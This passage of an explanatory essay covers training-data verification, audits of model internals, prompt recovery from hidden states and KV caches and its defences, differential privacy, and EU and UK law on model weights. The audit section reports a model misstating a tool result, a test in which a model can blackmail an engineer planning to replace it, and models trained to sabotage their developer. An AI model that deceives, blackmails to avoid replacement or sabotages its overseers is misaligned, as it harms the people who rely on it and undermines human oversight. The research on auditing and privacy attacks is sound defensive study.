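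Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea to claims about data. If a verifier starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁ and retrains on the declared data, she gets weights Ŵᵢ, which should be close to the reported Wᵢ. She calculates

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

which is the gap between the two results relative to how far the weights moved. She accepts anything below a small threshold, to allow for differences in hardware.

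Retraining takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues added a lighter test based on the traces that recent data leaves in a model. They measure how much lower the model's loss is on a training text than its average loss on held-out text. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, this difference was on average greatest at the checkpoint saved just after the model had trained on the text, and then faded. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly preceded it. With 1% of the data, the new tests added about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

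A dishonest developer might still search for a false dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, the protocol computes a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to set the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document then changes the entire order, so the saved checkpoints no longer match the altered dataset.

The protocol is weakest against small additions. The verifier can't run the low-compute test on undeclared documents because she doesn't have them, so she has to retrain the right segment. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, and rerunning three of them takes a sixth of the compute used for the original training. Three random choices would include an affected segment about 90% of the time if the developer had added data to half the segments, but only 17% of the time if he had added it to one. A large addition makes the weights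 move unusually far, so she can see where to look, but a modest one may not. Choi and colleagues say that the method can't yet detect copyright violations, so it wouldn't help a novelist whose single book is missing from the declared data. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, because the data for that stage doesn't exist before training begins.

Later work tries to do this without showing the verifier any data. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as how many documents contain a passage from a given novel. *Verifiable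 Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that these proofs are hard to scale because they have to cover gradients, the optimiser's memory and random sampling as well as the model itself.

Some newer systems reduce the work by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's response to a declared dataset in under a second, without proving each step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a measure similar to the loss to prove claimed properties of the finished weights, so the proof doesn't get larger as training gets longer. These systems could support a hospital's claim that a model was trained on approved medical records. But a low loss on those records doesn't rule out other data. To prove that no other data was used, a developer needs a proof of the entire training run from its random start, or a verifier who can rerun parts of it.

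### From a lead to a finding

In the language-switching case, a wrong lead would only have made Anthropic search its own data needlessly. A regulator who accuses a company needs much better evidence, and another case from the same audit shows why. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a tool rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected an intentional lie. The attribution graph suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer rather than the tool's. Descriptions mentioned deception only after the model had given the false report, but someone who saw just those descriptions could easily have concluded that it had planned to deceive.

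Finding no trace of something is also weak evidence that it is absent. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and gets the chance to blackmail him. The NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 openly voiced it, apparently because the researchers had used the NLA to describe only 50 tokens of each long reply and usually missed the relevant passage.

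A failed audit, like a negative membership test, is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. If an audit succeeds about 13% of the time, as on the auditing benchmark, and never gives a false alarm, one failure lowers the estimated probability of a hidden motive only from 10% to 8.8%. Repeating the audit helps if the failures are due to chance. On the benchmark's target, ten runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, though the overseer would still have to recognise the correct report among as many as nine wrong ones. On a different model, the NLA might read the wrong layer every time, and then more runs wouldn't help.

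Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can weaken the signals most contamination detectors rely on. Readings of activations may have the same problem.

The usual reply is that no one should rely on a single tool. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's whole audit on five models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the main reason to read a model's internals is to find hidden aims.

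### Giving an outside auditor access

An outside auditor could check such findings if she had access to the model's states, but a developer can't simply send them to her, because anyone with the weights can reconstruct users' prompts from a full set of hidden states. Sending NLA descriptions of the states instead is no safer, since they sometimes contain the input text word for word.

A better arrangement is to bring the auditor's tools to the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a version of this for verifying training. The developer gives the verifier only hashes of the weights and data. Both sides use a computing cluster they trust, and the developer checks that it has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer then loads the files, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes and runs the verifier's tests.

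The same set-up would work for activations. The auditor supplies a probe or a verbaliser and the rules for counting its results. The cluster computes the states from logged conversations, applies the auditor's tools and releases only totals, such as the share of conversations in which descriptions mention a test. The developer can't substitute harmless states, because the cluster computes the states itself from weights that match the hash. The auditor would still have to trust that the conversations are a fair sample, so she should be the one to choose them, at random, from a list of hashes that the developer committed to earlier.

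Totals can reveal private facts if the questions are narrow. For example, an auditor who asks how many conversations mention a named patient's warfarin prescription learns something about that patient if the answer is "one". The two sides would need to agree on the questions in advance and withhold small counts. If the auditor needs to read individual descriptions, she can write her own prompts or use conversations from people who have agreed to let her. Anthropic drew its comparison conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used for training, but that permission doesn't obviously cover showing the conversations to an outside auditor.

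She would also need more time than the three working days outside testers had with Opus 4.6. That may be enough to run prepared behavioural tests, but training an NLA took a day and a half for a much smaller set-up, not counting the time to read and check its descriptions. A developer would therefore have to provide trained tools along with the model or start the outside audit earlier.

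## Protecting internal states, and what the law says about them

Parties other than auditors may also hold a model's internal states. Commercial services routinely move and store these states to save memory, time or money, usually without the user knowing.

### Where states leave the user's control

In split inference, the server receives the hidden states of a user's prompt. Something similar happens when a model is too big for one machine and operators spread it over several. Each machine passes its hidden states to the next, as *Federated Attention* (2025) describes, and if the machines have different owners, any owner can keep a copy. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) is about attacks on such systems.

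Noor, Rafee and colleagues write in *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) that a single session's KV cache can use tens of gigabytes, so operators move caches from the graphics processor to ordinary memory, disks or shared storage. Luo and colleagues point out that this happens even in services that run the model on trusted hardware, a part of a chip whose contents the operator can't read. The cache leaves the protected part by design, so a cloud company can read it without breaking into anything.

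Companies also send text embeddings to outside firms that run vector databases. Some services let customers share a cache, which allows the timing attacks described earlier.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks of all these kinds, mostly on their own machines and on public collections of text. Chenchen Gu and colleagues came closest to a real attack in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They timed replies from commercial services and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. But they used their own accounts and read nobody else's prompts. It is hard to know whether anyone has used these methods against real users, because a thief who copies a cache may leave little trace.

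The best-known incidents exposed plain text, which nobody had to reconstruct from a model's internal state. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. An operator should therefore secure its text logs first, but this helps little if the same prompts remain in an unprotected cache.

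### Limiting cache sharing

An operator can stop timing attacks between customers by giving each customer a separate cache, but this slows responses because customers can't reuse each other's cached prompts. *CachePrune* reports that for a 10,000-token prompt on Mistral-7B, the wait for the first token can be up to 14 times longer without reuse. The operator can still let each customer reuse their own earlier prompts, which recovers some of the speed.

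*CachePrune* shares only the parts of a prompt that a privacy filter does not mark as sensitive. In one collection of search questions, users had written 8.8% of the text in the prompts, and the rest was instructions and retrieved documents. A filter for names, account numbers and similar details marked 2.3% of the users' words as sensitive. Even with these words excluded, the system reused up to 94.57% of tokens and shortened the wait by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with no sharing.

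An attacker can no longer confirm a marked word by timing, but can still confirm any sensitive word that the filter misses. She can also try to infer the hidden words from the surrounding text, which worked exactly in 2.2% of cases and approximately in 6.4%. The choice of filter matters more than these figures suggest, because a filter of this kind might well let a sentence like "The patient takes warfarin", which contains no name or account number, into the shared cache. For medical prompts, it would be safer to share only the operator's own instructions and public documents.

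### Why noise has worked badly

Another defence is to add random noise to a state before storing or sending it. The noise has to be large enough to hide the prompt and small enough for the model to keep working. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) studied this trade-off for Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve.

Suppose noise changes the state h by δ. The cost is the change in the model's next-token probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For small changes the average cost is about

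½ δᵀFδ

The matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction in the state. The formula is quadratic because the cost is lowest at δ = 0, so it starts out flat there and then curves upwards. If the noise has covariance Σ, meaning the matrix that gives its variance in each direction, the average cost is

½ tr(FΣ)

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

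The formula allows the most noise where the predictions are least sensitive, but putting all the noise there leaves the rest of the state unprotected. Take a state of two numbers, where F is 1 for the first number and 0.01 for the second, and let the noise degrade the predictions by 0.5, as the formula measures it. If the defender puts all the noise on the second number, it can have a variance of 100, or a typical size of 10. Two prompts whose states are (0, 0) and (1, 1) are then very hard to tell apart for an attacker who measures the ordinary distance between states. But an attacker who knows where the noise is can ignore the second number and identify the prompt every time from the first, which has no noise.

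Bell built the same trap at full scale on Mistral-7B. The defence put noise into 128 of the state's 4,096 directions, chosen because noise there cost little and different prompts differed a lot. An attacker who used ordinary distance picked the right prompt out of 500 only 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other kinds of noise at the same cost. The defence seemed about 13 times better. Then Bell gave the attacker the covariance of the noise, and she ranked each candidate state h_c by

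(h̃ − h_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̃ − h_c)

where h̃ is the noisy state. This divides each squared difference by the noise in that direction, so noisy directions count for little. (Where Σ has no inverse, the attack first adds a small constant to it.) She now picked the right prompt 100% of the time, at every noise level.

The defence would have been useless even against the weaker attacker, because it ruined the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the undisturbed model's predictions was about 7 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), which means the tokens that model expected became roughly a thousand times less probable on average. The other defences in the comparison that produced the 13-fold gain had ruined the predictions too.

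Spreading the noise over every direction avoids the trap but leaves too little noise in each. Suppose the predictions are equally sensitive to all d directions and the allowed cost is K. The formula then limits the total variance to 2K, so at least one direction has a variance of 2K/d or less. If two states differ by ρ along that direction, the squared difference is at least

ρ²d / 2K

times the noise variance. The wider the model, the more clearly such a pair stands out. Bell proves the same limit for unequal sensitivities, but it concerns the worst possible pair of states, and real prompts need not differ in that direction.

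The measurements on real prompts are therefore more important. Bell tried 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on five models. A setting passed if the noisy model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at least half the time and the best attacker picked the right prompt out of 50,000 at most half the time. These are low standards for usefulness and privacy, but no setting met both. When the required match rate was lowered to 20%, still none passed, and at 10% three did, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

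One kind of noise did protect prompts reliably. It gives every number in the state an equal share of the cost:

Σ = (2K/d) · diag(1/Fᵢᵢ)

At its high setting, the best attacker succeeded at most 0.1% of the time at all 32 combinations of model and layer, though the model was then of little use. Bell also tested it against an attacker who had the states of all 32 tokens of a passage from GPT-2 Small's middle layer, and who had trained an inverter on that exact kind of noise:

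| Noise | Passages recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Same variance for every number, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Variance divided by Fᵢᵢ, σ = 5 | 0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows use the same σ but different amounts of noise, because dividing by Fᵢᵢ changes the variance. So they don't show which kind of noise is better for the same loss in model performance.

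Bell's main test covered single states from short passages, but not KV caches. Luo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the KV cache of LLaMA-7B, which reduced the model's score on a reading-comprehension test from 0.646 to zero. Their improved matching attack still recovered nearly all of the prompt from the last layer, with a ROUGE-L of 0.979. Other forms of distortion might work better than Gaussian noise. Bell tried a trained compression step, but none of its 44 settings met the requirements for both privacy and usefulness.

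### A model designed for noisy states

Bell concluded that the model has to change, and trained a small one from scratch to show how. Its state has two parts, a "trunk" of 64 or 128 numbers and a much larger memory. Only the trunk directly affects the output, and the memory influences the trunk only through a connection that starts out very weak. A defender can therefore add heavy noise to the memory, which contains most of the differences between prompts, with little effect on the predictions.

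Bell scored how much more a model gains from well-placed noise than from equal noise everywhere, against an attacker who knows the noise. The version of the new model with the smallest trunk scored between 20 and 33, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for an ordinary model of the same size and 9.3 for the best existing model. Bell reports that the new model falls within a range of moderate privacy and usefulness that no Gaussian noise setting reached on ordinary models.

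But the new design predicts text much worse. Its loss was 1.57 to 1.85 nats higher than the ordinary model's, so on average it gave the correct next token only a fifth to a sixth of the probability that the ordinary model did. The gap did not close with size, and reached 2.15 nats in tests on models of up to 1 billion weights. Scores for the same design also varied between training runs, from about 10 to 32. No commercial operator would accept predictions this much worse, so the design is not yet a usable defence, though it is evidence that the trade-off depends on the architecture.

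### Disguising the cache

Luo and colleagues' KV-Cloak changes the cache in a way that the server can reverse, so the model's answers stay practically the same. The system treats a block of 16 tokens as a table K with one row per token, and stores

K′ = SP(K + A)M

S and M are secret matrices that mix the rows and the columns. P shuffles the rows, in a new random order for every block. A adds unusually large numbers as a marker, which the server uses to work out how the rows moved. The server doesn't need to put the rows back in order, because attention adds up contributions from all tokens and each key already carries its position.

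The shuffle is there because S and M alone are easy to break. An attacker who can send her own prompts and see the disguised caches could compare caches of known prompts and solve for both matrices. With the shuffle, each block has 16! possible orders (about 20 trillion), which Luo and colleagues argue is too many for her to try.

In the paper's tests, KV-Cloak took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of the time needed to process the prompt. Encrypting the cache with AES, the standard cipher, took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte, nearly as long as processing the prompt. None of the paper's three attacks recovered anything useful from caches disguised by KV-Cloak.

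*When Shuffling Fails*, published in November 2026, gets round the shuffle with a prompt that repeats a single token. At the first layer, every copy of that token has the same value vector, so all 16 rows are identical and shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marker still moves, and it can be in just 16 places. The 20 trillion orders therefore produce only 16 different caches. When the attacker subtracts one from another, everything they have in common cancels, leaving

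(sᵢ − sⱼ)aᵀ

Here a is the marker row, and sᵢ and sⱼ are two columns of S. From these differences she can calculate both the marker and S, and because she knows which token she repeated, she can also calculate M. Luo and colleagues added the marker partly to deal with the problem of repeated tokens, but it exposes the secrets.

A prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials, while 1,024 tokens were enough in 60. After that, the attacker could read any other user's cache protected by the same secrets. On 3,000 real chatbot prompts, she recovered every token in each complete block, but not their order within the block. A language model could put the tokens into a plausible order, though for some purposes the order hardly matters. In 100 invented cases involving data such as passwords and card numbers, the unordered tokens were enough to identify the right value among 100 candidates 97.5%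 of the time.

KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw. Replacing the secrets cut recovery to 0.4%, but only until the attacker repeated her calculation. Giving each customer separate secrets would therefore stop her from using her own prompts to read other customers' caches. Even then, the operator would be relying on a scheme with no proof of security instead of a standard cipher that has withstood decades of attempts to break it.

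### Encryption and trusted hardware

*When Shuffling Fails* proposes such a replacement, called VeilKV. It encrypts each user's private part of the cache and detects any tampering, while users can still share the cache for public text such as the operator's instructions. The scheme ran correctly in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

AES encryption probably adds far less overhead than Luo and colleagues reported. Their figure, which would make encryption look impractical, comes from a simple implementation that they did not optimise. Modern processors have built-in instructions for AES and can commonly encrypt several gigabytes per second on a single core. The overhead still has to be measured on a busy service.

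Encryption in storage doesn't hide the cache from whoever runs the model, because the processor has to decrypt the cache to use it. Homomorphic encryption would allow computing on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for large models. The practical alternative is trusted hardware, a chip that encrypts its own memory and gives the user a signed statement of which software it is running. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that this protection slowed most typical requests on Nvidia's H100 by less than 7%. If the cache leaves the chip, it stays protected only if the chip encrypts it first.

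Trusted hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using a device that cost less than $1,000 and connects to the server's memory. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected Nvidia processor appear protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest cloud company would have but most thieves would not.

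Vector databases are harder to encrypt well because searching means comparing vectors, and the search program normally needs them unencrypted. Rotating all the vectors by a secret matrix preserves the distances between them, so searches still work. But vec2vec, the method described earlier for translating between embedding spaces, relies on the pattern of distances that the spaces share, so it might well undo the rotation.

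### Splitting the tokens among servers

In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) propose Cascade, a scheme that gives each server only some of a prompt's tokens and coordinates the servers so that together they can still run the model. The researchers report that Cascade resists their own matching attack and earlier ones, and that it is efficient in computation and communication.

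This defense works because matching needs the earlier tokens. If a server is missing the three tokens before the one it holds, an attacker there has to guess all four at once. With Llama 3's vocabulary, that gives about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations.

The server can still read its own tokens if it receives their first-layer states, which don't depend on neighbouring tokens. A server that holds *war* and *farin* knows the drug is warfarin, and a language model may be able to guess some of the missing words around it. The protection also fails if the servers combine what they have. Three servers rented from the same cloud company would give little more protection than one, so a user needs operators with good reason not to cooperate.

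### Training with a privacy guarantee

None of these defences affects what a model's weights reveal about its training data. The main defence there is differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the outcome of training. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ

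A small ε means training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the example, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Martín Abadi and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) how to train neural networks this way. At each step, the developer computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, she shortens it to C, so that no example can pull the weights very far. She then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and updates the weights. An accounting method tracks the total ε over all the steps.

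The guarantee holds against every possible test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If a membership test has a false-positive rate of F, its true-positive rate can't exceed

e^ε · F + δ

With ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test can find at most about 0.74% of members. The best test in Banaei and colleagues' study of an ordinary model found 2.9% at that rate. With ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit, although actual tests usually find far fewer members than the formula allows. The noise that Luo and colleagues added to caches had an ε of 100 million, so describing it as differentially private gives no information about its safety.

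Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights released in 2025, has a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2. Google found no sign that it had memorised its training text, but said its abilities were similar to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is a large loss of ability for a commercial developer, though it may be acceptable for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' records for one narrow task.

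The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example, which for VaultGemma is a passage of 1,024 tokens. A diagnosis that appears in a single passage is well protected, but if it appears in eight, the effective ε rises to about 16. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 passages, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection for the book as a whole. To protect patients, a hospital has to count everything about one patient as a single example, which requires more noise for the same ε.

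### Are weights and hidden states personal data?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to any information about a person who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. If a model's weights contain such information, the people it describes may have a right to see it and to have it corrected or deleted.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that the weights of a language model contain no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into statistical relationships, so the weights hold no record that refers to a particular person. It acknowledged that researchers had extracted training data but doubted that such attacks were a realistic means of identifying people. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of a service but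 not to the model itself. It added that a developer still needs a legal basis for training on personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's training data from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, even unintentionally. Authorities should consider what tests the developer has run, including tests for membership inference, extraction and model inversion.

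The board's approach fits the evidence better. Splitting text into tokens doesn't prevent storage, since Llama 3.1 70B can write out almost an entire novel. But most training documents leave too faint a trace for anyone to extract, so the evidence doesn't support the opposite extreme either. Details about a private person mentioned once are probably much harder to extract than the text of Harry Potter. A developer who wants to call a model anonymous should therefore test it on personal details that appear repeatedly in the training data, where extraction is most likely to succeed.

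Hidden states need to be considered separately from weights because they come from the prompt a user has just typed. Nikolaou and colleagues mention the Hamburg paper in discussing their theorem, and argue that a system that stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's text. Bell likewise calls a stored activation "a functionally lossless record of the user's input". These arguments don't refute the Hamburg authority's position on weights, but they do mean that its reasoning can't be applied to a KV cache.

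"Lossless" is also too strong in practice for a single last-token state, but the GDPR can apply without exact recovery. If a probe can detect from a state that a named customer asked about blood thinners, that is information about the customer's health.

Whether a state counts as personal data may also depend on the holder's resources. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people concerned. A cloud company that has the model's weights and the account names would struggle to argue that it can't identify them. Someone with unlabelled states from an unknown model has a better argument, but it would weaken if the weights leaked. A prudent holder would treat a state as having the same legal status as the prompt unless it has tested what can be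 recovered from the state.

### Does a model contain the works it learned from?

Copyright law raises the narrower question of whether the weights contain a copy of a work. In November 2025, two courts gave apparently opposite answers within a week of each other.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorising lyrics in a model is an act of reproduction, and so is delivering them to a user. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the exception for text and data mining covered copying to assemble the training data, but not the training itself. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the model produced the lyrics when asked for the text or refrain of a named song, and the court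 considered them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. GEMA didn't have to show where in the weights the lyrics were stored. Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the court's finding that the songs are "reproducibly fixed in the models", regardless of how memorisation works in detail.

In London, the High Court dismissed the photo agency Getty Images' claim of secondary infringement against Stability AI on 4 November. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The remaining question was whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available in the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an infringing copy, but only if it is or contains a copy. Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence,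 the weights had never stored a copy.

The German and British courts had different evidence, so their rulings conflict less than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests when it calls them directly contradictory. GEMA showed that a model reproduced its songs. As Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) makes clear, Getty didn't try to prove that the weights contained its photographs. It argued that it didn't have to, because making the weights in the UK would have infringed its rights. A British claimant who could extract a work from a model would be in a much stronger position. In the United States, the judge in Richard Kadrey's case against Meta didn't decide whether weights are copies and found little proof that the model reproduced the books. That is consistent with the later measurements, in which almost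 none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* could be extracted.

Neither European ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and MME (2026) notes that the case could go from Munich's Higher Regional Court to the EU's Court of Justice. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno may not copy certain songs or train on them without permission, and must disclose related profits. That ruling isn't final either. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini model that infringe copyright. A ruling about answers wouldn't necessarily settle the legal status of weights.

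Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reports, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* covers the hearing at the Court of Appeal in 2026. Even if Getty wins, the ruling might change little for online services. Taylor Wessing (2026) point out that UK users download the weights of one version of Stable Diffusion, while the web version runs on servers abroad. If the weights are the infringing copy, Stability imports that copy only with the downloadable version.

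The Munich court's reasoning depends on the work being reproducible. It clearly covers lyrics that a model produces in response to a simple question. It is less clear whether the reasoning would cover a passage that is memorised by a statistical measure but that the model would write out only once in 10²¹ attempts. Rights holders who can extract passages from a model therefore have much better evidence than those with a positive membership test, which shows at most that a developer used the work.

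Copyright and data protection law can also lead to different results for the same model. For example, a model that paraphrases a patient's diagnosis may disclose personal data without copying anyone's text.

### What to keep and what to delete

A service that deletes a conversation after 30 days but keeps its KV cache, hidden states or embeddings hasn't really deleted it. The same deadline should apply to this data, including backups and samples kept for safety research. Caches can usually be deleted sooner, since they mostly save time within a conversation or when a user returns soon afterwards.

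Encryption makes deletion easier. If each user's cache has its own key, the operator can destroy that key and make every copy of the cache unreadable at once, even copies on disks it can't easily reach. KV-Cloak uses the same secrets for every user, so the operator can't destroy them without making every user's cache unreadable.

The hashes suggested earlier for checking logs can also reveal deleted messages. Someone who has the plain hash of a short message, such as "I take warfarin", can try likely messages until one matches. Adding a long random string to each message before hashing prevents this, provided that the operator deletes the string along with the message.

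A court can stop a company from deleting data. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. Not storing hidden states reduces what a company may have to preserve or hand over.

Deleting something from weights is much harder. The Hamburg authority would let a person demand that a service stop producing false or private statements about them, but not that the developer change the model. A filter on the output could meet that demand. Under the European board's opinion, however, an authority can order a developer to erase unlawfully used data and, if lesser measures aren't enough, the model itself. A filter wouldn't satisfy such an order because the information would still be in the weights, and anyone who obtained the weights could remove the filter.

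The only sure way to remove a document's influence is to retrain without it. This is affordable if the document was used only in fine-tuning and the developer kept the earlier weights, but rarely if it was part of pretraining. Developers therefore have good reason to remove personal details and duplicates before training, and to leave sensitive collections for the last stage, which they can undo. Once they publish the weights, even retraining doesn't help, because they can't recall the copies others have downloaded.
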